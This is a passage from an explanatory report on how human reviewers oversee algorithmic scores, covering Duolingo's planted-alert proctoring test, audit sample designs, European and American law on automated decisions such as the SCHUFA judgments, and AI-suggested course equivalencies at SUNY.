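of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two proctors agreed on 95 per cent of sessions, and chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, which is much less impressive than the 95 per cent figure.

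Kappa cannot detect errors that reviewers share, and software can cause such errors. About 90 per cent of Duolingo's proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. That could be because the detector is accurate and the proctors are competent, or because the detector is mediocre and the proctors follow its suggestions. Duolingo could distinguish the two by comparing how often proctors agree with one another with and without the alert.

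Reviewers may also agree because they work under the same rules. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer concluded that it had been necessary.

### Duolingo's false alerts

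Duolingo has also run one of the few published tests with planted cases in real work. Belzak and colleagues chose 170 exam sessions at random from those in which the typing model had raised no alert, proctors had found no misconduct and nobody had asked for a second review. They attached a false alert for copy-typing (copying text from another source) to each session and mixed them into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors did not know about the planted cases, and the candidates kept the certificates they had already received.

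The first round ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025, before Duolingo told proctors to look for evidence beyond the typing. The second, with 170 different sessions, ran from 15 to 31 July, under the new guidelines. The researchers also looked at how proctors handled genuine alerts in the two periods.

| Alerts that proctors rejected | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts, all candidates | 50% | 71% |
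| False alerts, Western candidates | 68% | 87% |
| False alerts, Indian candidates | 40% | 58% |
| False alerts, Chinese candidates | 18% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

"Western" here means American, Canadian or French. In both rounds the proctors rejected false alerts far more often than genuine ones, so they were clearly responding to something in the recordings and not just approving every alert. But they still upheld half of the false alerts in the first round and more than a quarter in the second.

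The typing model wrongly flags about 1 per cent of honest candidates. If proctors treat those alerts as they treated the planted ones, the share of honest candidates with a wrongly upheld alert is:

first round: 1% × 0.50 = 0.5%

second round: 1% × 0.29 = 0.29%

For every 100,000 honest candidates, reviewers would wrongly uphold 500 alerts under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones. If the model wrongly flagged each group equally often, the first-round figures would be 320 per 100,000 for Western candidates, 600 for Indian candidates and 820 for Chinese candidates.

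The group figures are imprecise because each is based on only 15 to 30 candidates. With 15 Indian candidates in the first round, the true rate could easily be 25 percentage points higher or lower. The gap between Chinese and Western candidates in that round was still statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). In the second round that gap was no longer significant, but the gap between Indian and Western candidates was significant (*p* = 0.029). Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and candidates may be partly responsible, since 70 per cent of the proctors are in the Americas or Europe and only 13 per cent are in Asia. The experiment did not test that explanation.

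### How far to trust the 0.29 per cent

The estimate is probably too low, because the planted alerts may have been easier to reject than real mistakes. The model had found nothing suspicious in these sessions. Its average output was about −6.2 on a log-odds scale, which corresponds to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^6.2) = 0.2 per cent

In a real false alert, the candidate's typing does resemble copying, and the candidate may also pause or look away in ways that seem to confirm the alert. The researchers also left out borderline sessions that proctors had sent for a second review. If proctors rejected only 40 per cent of real false alerts, 0.6 per cent of honest candidates would have an alert wrongly upheld, about twice the estimate.

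The rejection rate of 71 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from 170 sessions. Its margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the estimate would range from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent even if planted alerts were perfect substitutes for real ones. Accounting for each proctor having judged several alerts would widen the margin somewhat.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new guidelines, because the two rounds were five months apart and used different sessions, and the test's design had changed in between. Duolingo could have measured the guidelines' effect by giving the new ones to a random half of its proctors while the other half used the old ones during the same weeks.

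The rise in rejected genuine alerts, from 9 to 13 per cent, does not show whether proctors let more cheats through. Belzak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which proctors become more cautious and do let more through, but they acknowledge that they do not know which genuine alerts were correct. Suppose 18 per cent of genuine alerts were wrong, and proctors rejected those as often as they rejected the planted ones. They would then have rejected 0.18 × 0.50 = 9 per cent of genuine alerts in the first period and 0.18 × 0.71 = 13 per cent in the second, without rejecting any correct alerts. But if every genuine alert was correct, proctors let through 4 more cheats in every 100 under the new guidelines.

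### A test an auditor could run

An auditor could fill these gaps by combining several samples. The sizes below use the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

| Sample | Cases | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random real flags, thoroughly re-examined | 350 | Share of flags that are wrong, to within 5 percentage points |
| Planted false alerts | 100 | Share that reviewers reject, to within 10 points |
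| Planted correct alerts | 100 | Share that reviewers wrongly reject, to within 10 points |
| Planted false alerts for each group compared | 90 | An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 points between two groups |
| Real files given to two reviewers separately | 100 | How often they agree, to within 10 points |

Re-examining flagged cases gives an error rate to compare with the override rate. The person re-examining them should not see the score or the first reviewer's decision, and should have time to look for new evidence. If software alone settles the unflagged cases, the auditor should re-examine a sample of those in the same way.

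Planted false alerts should vary in difficulty. Some can be placed on ordinary files, as Duolingo's were. Others should be placed on files that the model scored close to the threshold and experts cleared after a full examination, since these resemble the model's real mistakes. For planted correct alerts, an exam board could pay people to take the test and copy from a second screen. Belzak and colleagues recommend using simulated or confirmed cheating in future studies. A lender could take closed files and change a figure that the reviewer ought to check against the payslips. The software has to block the result of every planted case so that no real person is refused.

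The auditor can also check for anchoring by showing some reviewers a high score and others a low one for the same file.

Small institutions will need longer to run these tests. The exam board with forty flagged sessions a week could collect 350 real flags in nine weeks. But reviewers might start to recognise false alerts if the board planted more than two or three a week, so planting 100 would take most of a year. The board should also spread the false alerts over as many reviewers as possible, because 100 alerts judged by five people give much less information about the whole team than 100 judged by fifty. Comparing nationalities takes even longer, because a test with about 25 candidates in each group, as in Duolingo's rounds, can reliably detect only gaps of nearly 40 points or more.

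The institution should set its pass mark before anyone sees the results. The ICO expects organisations to write down their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerances, and suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. An exam board might require its reviewers to reject at least 80 per cent of false alerts. For the board to be 95 per cent confident that they meet this standard, reviewers would need to reject at least 87 out of 100 false alerts in the test. The board would also need a pass mark for accepting correct alerts, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting everything.

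The report should give the override rate and the model's error rate side by side, and break the results down by score band, reviewer and group. Duolingo's first-round average of 50 per cent would have hidden the 18 per cent for Chinese candidates. If one group falls below the mark, the institution could send every upheld alert in that group to a second reviewer who has not seen the score, and keep doing so until a new round of planted cases shows that the first reviewers have improved.

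## What the law counts as a human decision

Tests like these measure how many errors an institution's reviewers catch, but courts and regulators usually ask whether a person took part in the decision in the way the law requires. Reviewers can meet that requirement and still miss most errors. A bank can also employ careful reviewers and still find that, legally, the company that supplied the score had already made the decision.

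Europe's best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right works as a ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

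### The SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a German woman applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent from a model built for that bank's loans. Read as a probability of repayment, that score implies about a one in seven chance of default, and TeamBank classed it as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

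She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its partners, and that the partners made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the Court of Justice what Article 22 meant.

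The Wiesbaden judges had noticed a gap in the GDPR's protection, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA did not owe the applicant that information. The bank might owe it but could not supply it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a probability about a person's ability to pay is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court found that three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The decision rested solely on automated processing because software alone had produced the score. It also affected the person significantly, since the Wiesbaden judges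 had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Under this reasoning, the bank's reviewer does not make the scoring any less automated, because she acts after SCHUFA has produced the score. Her involvement matters only because it affects how far the score determined the outcome. If she signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA has still made an automated decision. By the same logic, a proctoring company could count as the one deciding to cancel exam results if the testing organisation's reviewers uphold almost every flag it sends them.

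### How much reliance is too much

The Court gave no figure for "strongly". Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), points out that the same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would have to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He cites American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. His rule would be much easier to apply, but it would also cover a score that a landlord glanced at and ignored.

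A high refusal rate also does not show whether the score or the staff made the decision. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have followed the score, or they may have read the payslips and reached the same view, since people with low scores often have weak finances. A better test, which a rejected applicant has no way to run, would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's threshold, as Albright did with Kentucky's bail labels. If the bank refuses 20 per cent of those just above it and 90 per cent of those just below, although their finances are nearly identical, then the score is determining the outcome.

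German courts soon disagreed about what such an applicant has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split. Regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth inferred that the score had played a determining role, largely from SCHUFA's place in the credit market and from banks' letters, and awarded 1,000 and 3,000 euros in damages. A court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk of such influence was enough. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted concrete evidence about the particular refusal. A published summary of the Nuremberg ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), states that a mere possibility of influence is not enough.

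The higher courts also relied on lending rules that require banks to consider income and assets. Those rules are weak evidence about any one refusal, because the loan officer may not have followed them.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a partial answer in four cases against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and the types of data it had used, but they wanted to know how the procedure worked. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, but the Federal Court set those rulings aside and sent the cases back.

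Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that, under the new rule, SCHUFA owes a detailed explanation only for a score that was decisive for a decision with serious consequences. The applicant has to prove that the score was decisive, but the first step is easy. If she shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards, the court will presume that the score was decisive. The lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule in a commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026).

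The presumption covers a lot of people. TeamBank told the Hesse authority that it requests a SCHUFA score for every application. Suppose such a lender refuses 200 people, 120 because of the score and 80 because their income is plainly too low. All 200 refusals follow a score, so all 200 applicants can rely on the presumption. SCHUFA would need evidence that the lender refused the 80 for another reason, and that evidence is in the lender's files. A score supplier therefore has a new reason to care whether its customers keep proper decision records.

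Austrian authorities have also applied the Luxembourg test. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed in June 2026 that profiling is itself a decision when it largely guides what a third party does.

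### What the supplier has to explain

A second judgment from the European Court of Justice, in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. She asked about the logic involved so that she could understand the assessment and correct it if necessary.

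The Court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

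That suggestion is close to the counterfactuals discussed earlier, and it is just as poor at revealing errors in the data. The duty to show which data the agency used is more helpful for finding those errors. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

The Wiesbaden court applied this to the original case in late 2025. SCHUFA must name the personal data it actually used, rank them by their influence on the 85.96 per cent score, explain how changes in that data would have altered the score, and say why it counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, abstract or general information is not enough.

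TeamBank argued that the score was only one of several things it considered. According to PPC Land, the court still found the bank's reliance on the score strong enough, partly because the bank had a model made specifically for these loans. The judges also saw little reason for secrecy, since SCHUFA had by then announced a score that people could calculate themselves.

SCHUFA introduced that score in spring 2026. It uses twelve published criteria, each worth a set number of points, while the old system drew on more than 250 possible factors. People can now check the addition, but that does not make the points a good predictor of who will repay. The Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) contains a parliamentary question in which opposition members cited reports that some people's ratings had changed with the new model although their payment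 behaviour apparently had not. In its reply, the government said it had no information on how many credit agency entries were wrong.

The October 2026 rulings concern what SCHUFA told people by letter in 2023. If the Dresden court finds that the claimants are entitled to more information, those letters were inadequate, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that the court still has to determine how much more SCHUFA must reveal. Hubrig objects that people now get a full explanation only after the damage is done. Someone who finds a wrong entry in advance only has to write a letter, but if she finds it after a refusal, she may already have lost a flat.

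### Germany's exception and the proposal to loosen Article 22

A literal ban on automated credit scores would be hard to put into practice, because SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, far too many for people to check one by one.

The German parliament instead used the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, printed in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), came into force on 20 November 2026. It allows organisations to produce and use probabilities of a person's future behaviour for decisions about a contract, and it covers credit agencies' estimates of whether people can and will pay.

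The score may not concern a child or use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. The data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the data and criteria used, how much weight the most important ones carried, what the score means, and who received it.

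Under Section 37a, this disclosure does not depend on an earlier refusal, so Hubrig's objection should be much weaker for contract and credit scores in Germany. It remains important for scores the section does not cover, such as a welfare agency's estimate of fraud.

The section also gives people the right to contest a decision based on such a score, to give their side, and to have a natural person decide. It sets no other requirements for that person, who could be a trained loan officer with the whole file or a temporary worker who sees only the score. The right helps only people who use it, and the Cigna case suggests they may be a small minority.

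The EU consumer credit directive that the German act implements goes further by letting borrowers ask for human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if an employee also took part. Borrowers can get an explanation, give their view and have the lender review its decision.

Germany's exception may still face a challenge. The Court of Justice requires such a law to contain suitable safeguards, including human intervention, and section 37a was clearly drafted with that in mind. But the Court also said that member states may not fix in advance the balance between people's interests and a company's. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, complained that the draft did not create legal certainty and that a total ban on address data went too far.

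In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also have let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. That would have helped lenders, who now have to explain why no person could make the decision.

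Governments in the Council of the EU reportedly dropped the change from their compromise text. The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to any amendment, and until they do, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR sets conditions for decisions made without a person. The EU's AI Act also regulates decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include many that score borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants, or that detect cheating in tests.

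Article 14 is mostly about design, and requires the supplier to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

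Neither article generally requires anybody to examine each case. The main exception is software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must check a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a gate for such matches but often allows a switch for a loan. A lender could comply with Article 14 by giving its staff an effective override button, even if they never used it.

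Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an institution bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It cannot avoid this duty by pointing to a human reviewer, as it might under Article 22. But because the duty falls on the institution that made the decision, the gap the Wiesbaden judges noticed could recur if that institution knows little about a score somebody else produced. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

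Most of these duties are not yet in force. The EU had planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as credit and recruitment software, to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

### Britain and California define real involvement

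The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. It lets organisations use software alone to make significant decisions in most cases, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but anyone judging the matter must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also specify cases that do or do not qualify. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system, should weigh its recommendation alongside all the available data and other relevant factors, and should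 be more than a token presence.

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test into its rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses have to comply by 1 January 2027 when they make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business escapes the rules only if its reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
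- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The exam reviewer who plays minute 47 and could certify the candidate would meet the requirements. An employee who approves fifty refusals with one button would fail the second requirement, even if she were well trained and free to disagree. Businesses that don't meet the requirements must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a person.

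California's rule is better for an auditor because she can check three separate things, and the measures in the previous section can supply much of the evidence. But like the British Act, it creates an awkward incentive. A company that adds a reviewer avoids notices, explanations and opt-outs, so it benefits from a reviewer who is just good enough to count. This is a new form of Ben Green's objection to human oversight, and the cheapest reviewer who qualifies is unlikely to catch the most errors.

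### Clinicians who have to read the file

American states have been stricter with health insurers. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or health professional competent in the clinical issue may do that. They must first consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own clinician's recommendation. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas forbids insurers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

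All three laws leave insurers much freer to let software approve care than deny it. Nowak's aid model follows the same principle: software may put someone forward for aid, but only a person may turn them away. This makes sense when wrongful denials are the main concern, but it does nothing about wrongful approvals.

When Cigna's doctors rejected claims in bulk, state laws already required a doctor's review. The newer laws also describe what the doctor has to consider. If an insurer's log shows that nobody opened the patient's history, a regulator has good evidence of a breach. However, the laws set no minimum time per case, and state insurance law generally does not cover health plans that employers fund themselves.

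The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which software is a medical device. Under federal law, software that gives recommendations to a health professional is not regulated as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion.

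The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. It previously held that software should offer a list of options, and that giving a single recommendation could make a product a medical device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. It remains wary of software for urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

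A supplier passes this test by showing the evidence, logic and limits of the software in a form that a doctor could check. The test does not assess whether any doctor checks them. The sepsis experiment with 228 physicians also suggests that the number of options on the screen is a poor guide to how independently doctors think.

### A score that must not determine the sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how a judge may use a risk score. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

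Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in a sentence. Judges must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the score must warn them that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

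The requirement to give other reasons is easy to meet. The judge in the case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but nobody can check, and an honest judge who had started from the score might say the same. The Luxembourg court instead assessed influence using a finding about what banks do in almost all cases, which is harder for one decision-maker to explain away. A Wisconsin appeal court could similarly compare sentences for similar offenders on either side of a boundary between risk levels.

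The warnings usefully advise a judge to be sceptical, but they don't explain how much to adjust. Kentucky's experience suggests that official advice attached to a score may influence her more than a paragraph about the score's limits.

### The tests compared

The table shows what each rule requires of the person who decides or oversees. "Not specified" means the rule sets no such requirement, though other law may.

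| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Not specified | Not specified | The score must not play the determining role | Judged by how strongly the recipient relies on the score |
| German section 37a | Not specified | The person's own account, if she gives one | A natural person must decide | Only on request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Must be able to understand the system's limits and output | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | Not in every case, except for biometric matches |
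| UK Act and ICO guidance | Competence to disagree | All available data and other relevant factors | Power to go against the system | Active, not token |
| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | Must review and analyse |
| California health insurance law | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | Clinician's recommendation, history, circumstances | Only the clinician may deny care | Must consider the individual case |
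| FDA guidance | A health professional | The basis for each recommendation | Not specified | Must be possible, need not happen |
| *State v. Loomis* | A judge | Written warnings about the score | The score may not determine the sentence | Must state independent reasons |

Most of the rules in the table mention the reviewer's authority, and fewer mention actual review. That is understandable, since a regulator can check authority by reading a job description but has to look at real cases to learn whether anyone examined them. This leaves a gap, because reviewers with full authority often do not use it. None of these rules requires an institution to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

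### When the supplier may be liable

In an American case about a software supplier's share of responsibility, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers that used its recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and none hired him. One rejection reached him at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

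Workday argued, much as SCHUFA had, that its customers controlled the hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims to go ahead, accepting that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. On Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria.

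In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over, on a preliminary basis, to pursue the age discrimination claim as a group. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

*Mobley v. Workday* has no row in the table because it sets no standard for a reviewer. The legal question is what work the employer gave the software. If a recruiter examines every application and uses the score as one piece of evidence, applicants would find it harder to argue that Workday rejected them. If she sees only the applicants the software ranks highest, the rest have a much better argument, however carefully she reads the applications she gets.

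The American case and the SCHUFA judgment rest on different law, and a claim of discrimination is much harder to prove than a right to information. In both, however, a court can look at what the customer did with the score, even if the supplier's contract says that the customer decides. A supplier that wants to rely on the customer's judgement therefore has an interest in giving the customer enough information to exercise it.

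## What happens when an institution receives only a score

Suppose the testing organisation stopped reviewing flagged sessions and instead sent universities each candidate's certificate with the model's score attached. An admissions officer who opened a file and read "0.82" would have the same number the exam reviewer had, but almost no other information.

She does not know what the number measures. It could be the probability that somebody helped the candidate, the probability that a proctor would have cancelled the result, or the session's place in a ranking. If it is a probability, she does not know which candidates the supplier calibrated it on, or whether it is accurate for her university's applicants. She cannot play minute 47 and hear the second voice. If she rejects the candidate, the only reason she can give is that a company she has never dealt with produced a high number. The bank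 in the SCHUFA case had the same problem, because only the credit agency knew how it had calculated the score.

A decision-maker who receives only a score can reject every candidate above a certain number, which in effect lets the supplier's model decide, or she can ignore the score, which makes sending it pointless. To treat two candidates who both score 0.82 differently, she needs to know something about them that the score does not contain.

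### How colleges decide whether two courses match

American colleges face a version of this problem when students transfer. A student who moves from a community college to a university wants credit for the courses she has already passed. University staff and faculty decide whether each course is equivalent to one of their own, a process called *articulation*. If they decide a course is not equivalent, she may have to take much the same course again. Students who transferred between 2004 and 2009 lost about 43 per cent of their credits on average, according to a government study cited in GovTech's *University-Developed AI Tool Helps Simplify Transfer Process*.

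Reviewing every pair of courses by hand is impractical. In *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption*, Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos (2026) cite an estimate that California would have to evaluate at least 63 million possible equivalencies to redo the agreements between its 115 community colleges and nine University of California campuses.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In a small survey for *Automating Transfer Credit Assessment in Student Mobility* (2021), five professors judged the same seven pairs of courses. One professor would have given credit for six pairs and another for only one. Yet four of the five gave credit only if they rated the similarity above 7 out of 10, so they probably disagreed more about how similar the courses were than about how much similarity to require.

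Some disagreements are about what a course is for. Texas A&M requires its students to take a course on Texas government. Isaiah Vance, an administrator there, told GovTech that a course on Georgia's government might count, depending on whether the faculty care more about Texas or about how state governments work. Software can measure how similar the two course descriptions are, but the faculty still have to decide which of those aims matters more.

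### What staff and faculty did with the suggestions

Kwak and colleagues worked with the State University of New York (SUNY), a system of 64 institutions. They first asked the people who do this work what they thought of suggestions from SBERT, an existing language model.

SBERT turns the title and description of a course into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, so that courses with similar text get similar vectors. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the similarity is

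cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In one survey, 41 articulation staff from New York State each considered ten courses from Laney, a community college in California. For each course, they saw the seven most similar courses at UC Berkeley and either picked one as a match or said none was suitable. In the other survey, 19 SUNY faculty each did the same for eight outside courses, but the suggested courses were at their own institution.

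The staff picked one of the seven in 63 per cent of scenarios and the faculty in 59 per cent. Both groups complained that the software matched words instead of content. It paired "Topics in Algebra" with "Elements of Algebra", which might share little beyond the word "algebra". It also paired a general course on Asian-American communities with one on South Asian Americans.

One faculty member wrote that campuses use jargon differently, so that one college's "concurrent enrollment" is another's "dual enrollment". For that reason, they would not trust the AI's "percentage of confidence", or trust a less experienced colleague to make a sound decision from it. The second objection matters more for a receiving institution. An expert who sees a high percentage beside two algebra courses can draw on years of teaching algebra to reject the match, but a new member of staff may have only the percentage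 to go on. Institutions often buy such software so that less experienced staff can do the work.

The acceptance rates come from hypothetical scenarios, so nobody gained or lost credit. They measure how often participants found at least one of seven suggested courses acceptable. If people picked one course in 61 per cent of scenarios, they picked about 9 per cent of the courses they saw. The rates also don't show whether people chose correctly, because the researchers did not report how often the chosen course was a true equivalent, or how often "none of these" was a mistake.

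The staff survey comes from an earlier paper by Xu, Pardos and Pai, *Convincing the Expert* (2023), on reducing algorithm aversion among higher education administrators. According to Walden's *Reimagining Transfer with an AI-Powered Pilot* (2025), Pardos told a conference of registrars that experts can be especially prone to this aversion. That may well be true, but these objections were specific and mostly sound. A person who rejects "Elements of Algebra" because the content may differ is doing the job properly, and an institution that aimed only to increase acceptance might train her to stop making such objections.

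### Teaching the software how colleges describe their courses

Kwak and colleagues used the complaints to design a better method. They borrowed an idea from machine translation, in which researchers line up word vectors from different languages, and treated each college as if it had its own language.

The method learns a transformation for every college, written as a matrix *M*. To find the equivalent at college *j* of a course at college *i*, the software takes the course's vector *x_i* and calculates

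predicted position = *x_i* × *M_i* × *M_j*ᵀ

*M_i* moves the course into a space that all the colleges share, and *M_j*ᵀ moves it from there into the receiving college's space. Training adjusts the matrices until courses land as close as possible to the ones that SUNY's faculty had already accepted as equivalents. The researchers had 156,968 such pairs, and they trained on four fifths of them at a time and tested on the remaining fifth.

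The adjustment reduced the effect of shared words. At SUNY Cortland, eleven internship courses from different departments were close together before the adjustment because their titles all contained "Internship" and their descriptions contained little else. Afterwards, each was closer to other courses in its own subject.

| Method | Known match ranked first | Known match in the top five |
|---|---|---|
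| Best earlier method | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| SBERT, as used in the surveys | 41.3% | 71.3% |
| New method, with a newer language model and enrolment records | 76.4% | 92.8% |

This is a large improvement, and it would save staff a lot of searching. But the test covered only courses for which SUNY had already found a match. A registrar will also look up courses that have no equivalent at her college, and the table does not show how often the software suggests one anyway. The test also treats every past decision as correct. If faculty at one campus had been too strict about statistics courses for years, the software would score better by being too strict as well.

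The top-five figure has since appeared with less context. In their slides *Generative AI to Streamline Institutional and System Workflows*, Pardos and Borchers (2026) state that accuracy has risen from 60 per cent in 2019 to 92 per cent in 2026. The 92 per cent appears to be the share of known matches that the new method placed among its first five suggestions. A registrar who saw only the slide could easily think that 92 of every 100 suggestions were right. CourseWise, the software that grew out of this research, now offers one main suggestion per course, so 76 per cent would be the closer figure for her.

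She might also come across *Predicting Course Transferability Using Deep Embeddings and Traditional Classifiers*, which reports an F1 score between 0.971 and 0.996 for a rival method. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are right with the share of true matches that the software finds. The 92 per cent is a different measure, taken on different courses, so she can't tell from these figures which product would make fewer mistakes at her college.

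### A cut-off of 0.547

Software that always suggests the most similar course will suggest something even when no good match exists. To prevent this, Kwak and colleagues looked for a similarity threshold below which the software should suggest nothing. SUNY's established course pairs had an average similarity of 0.869, while random pairs with no agreement averaged 0.321. A threshold of 0.547 best separated the two groups.

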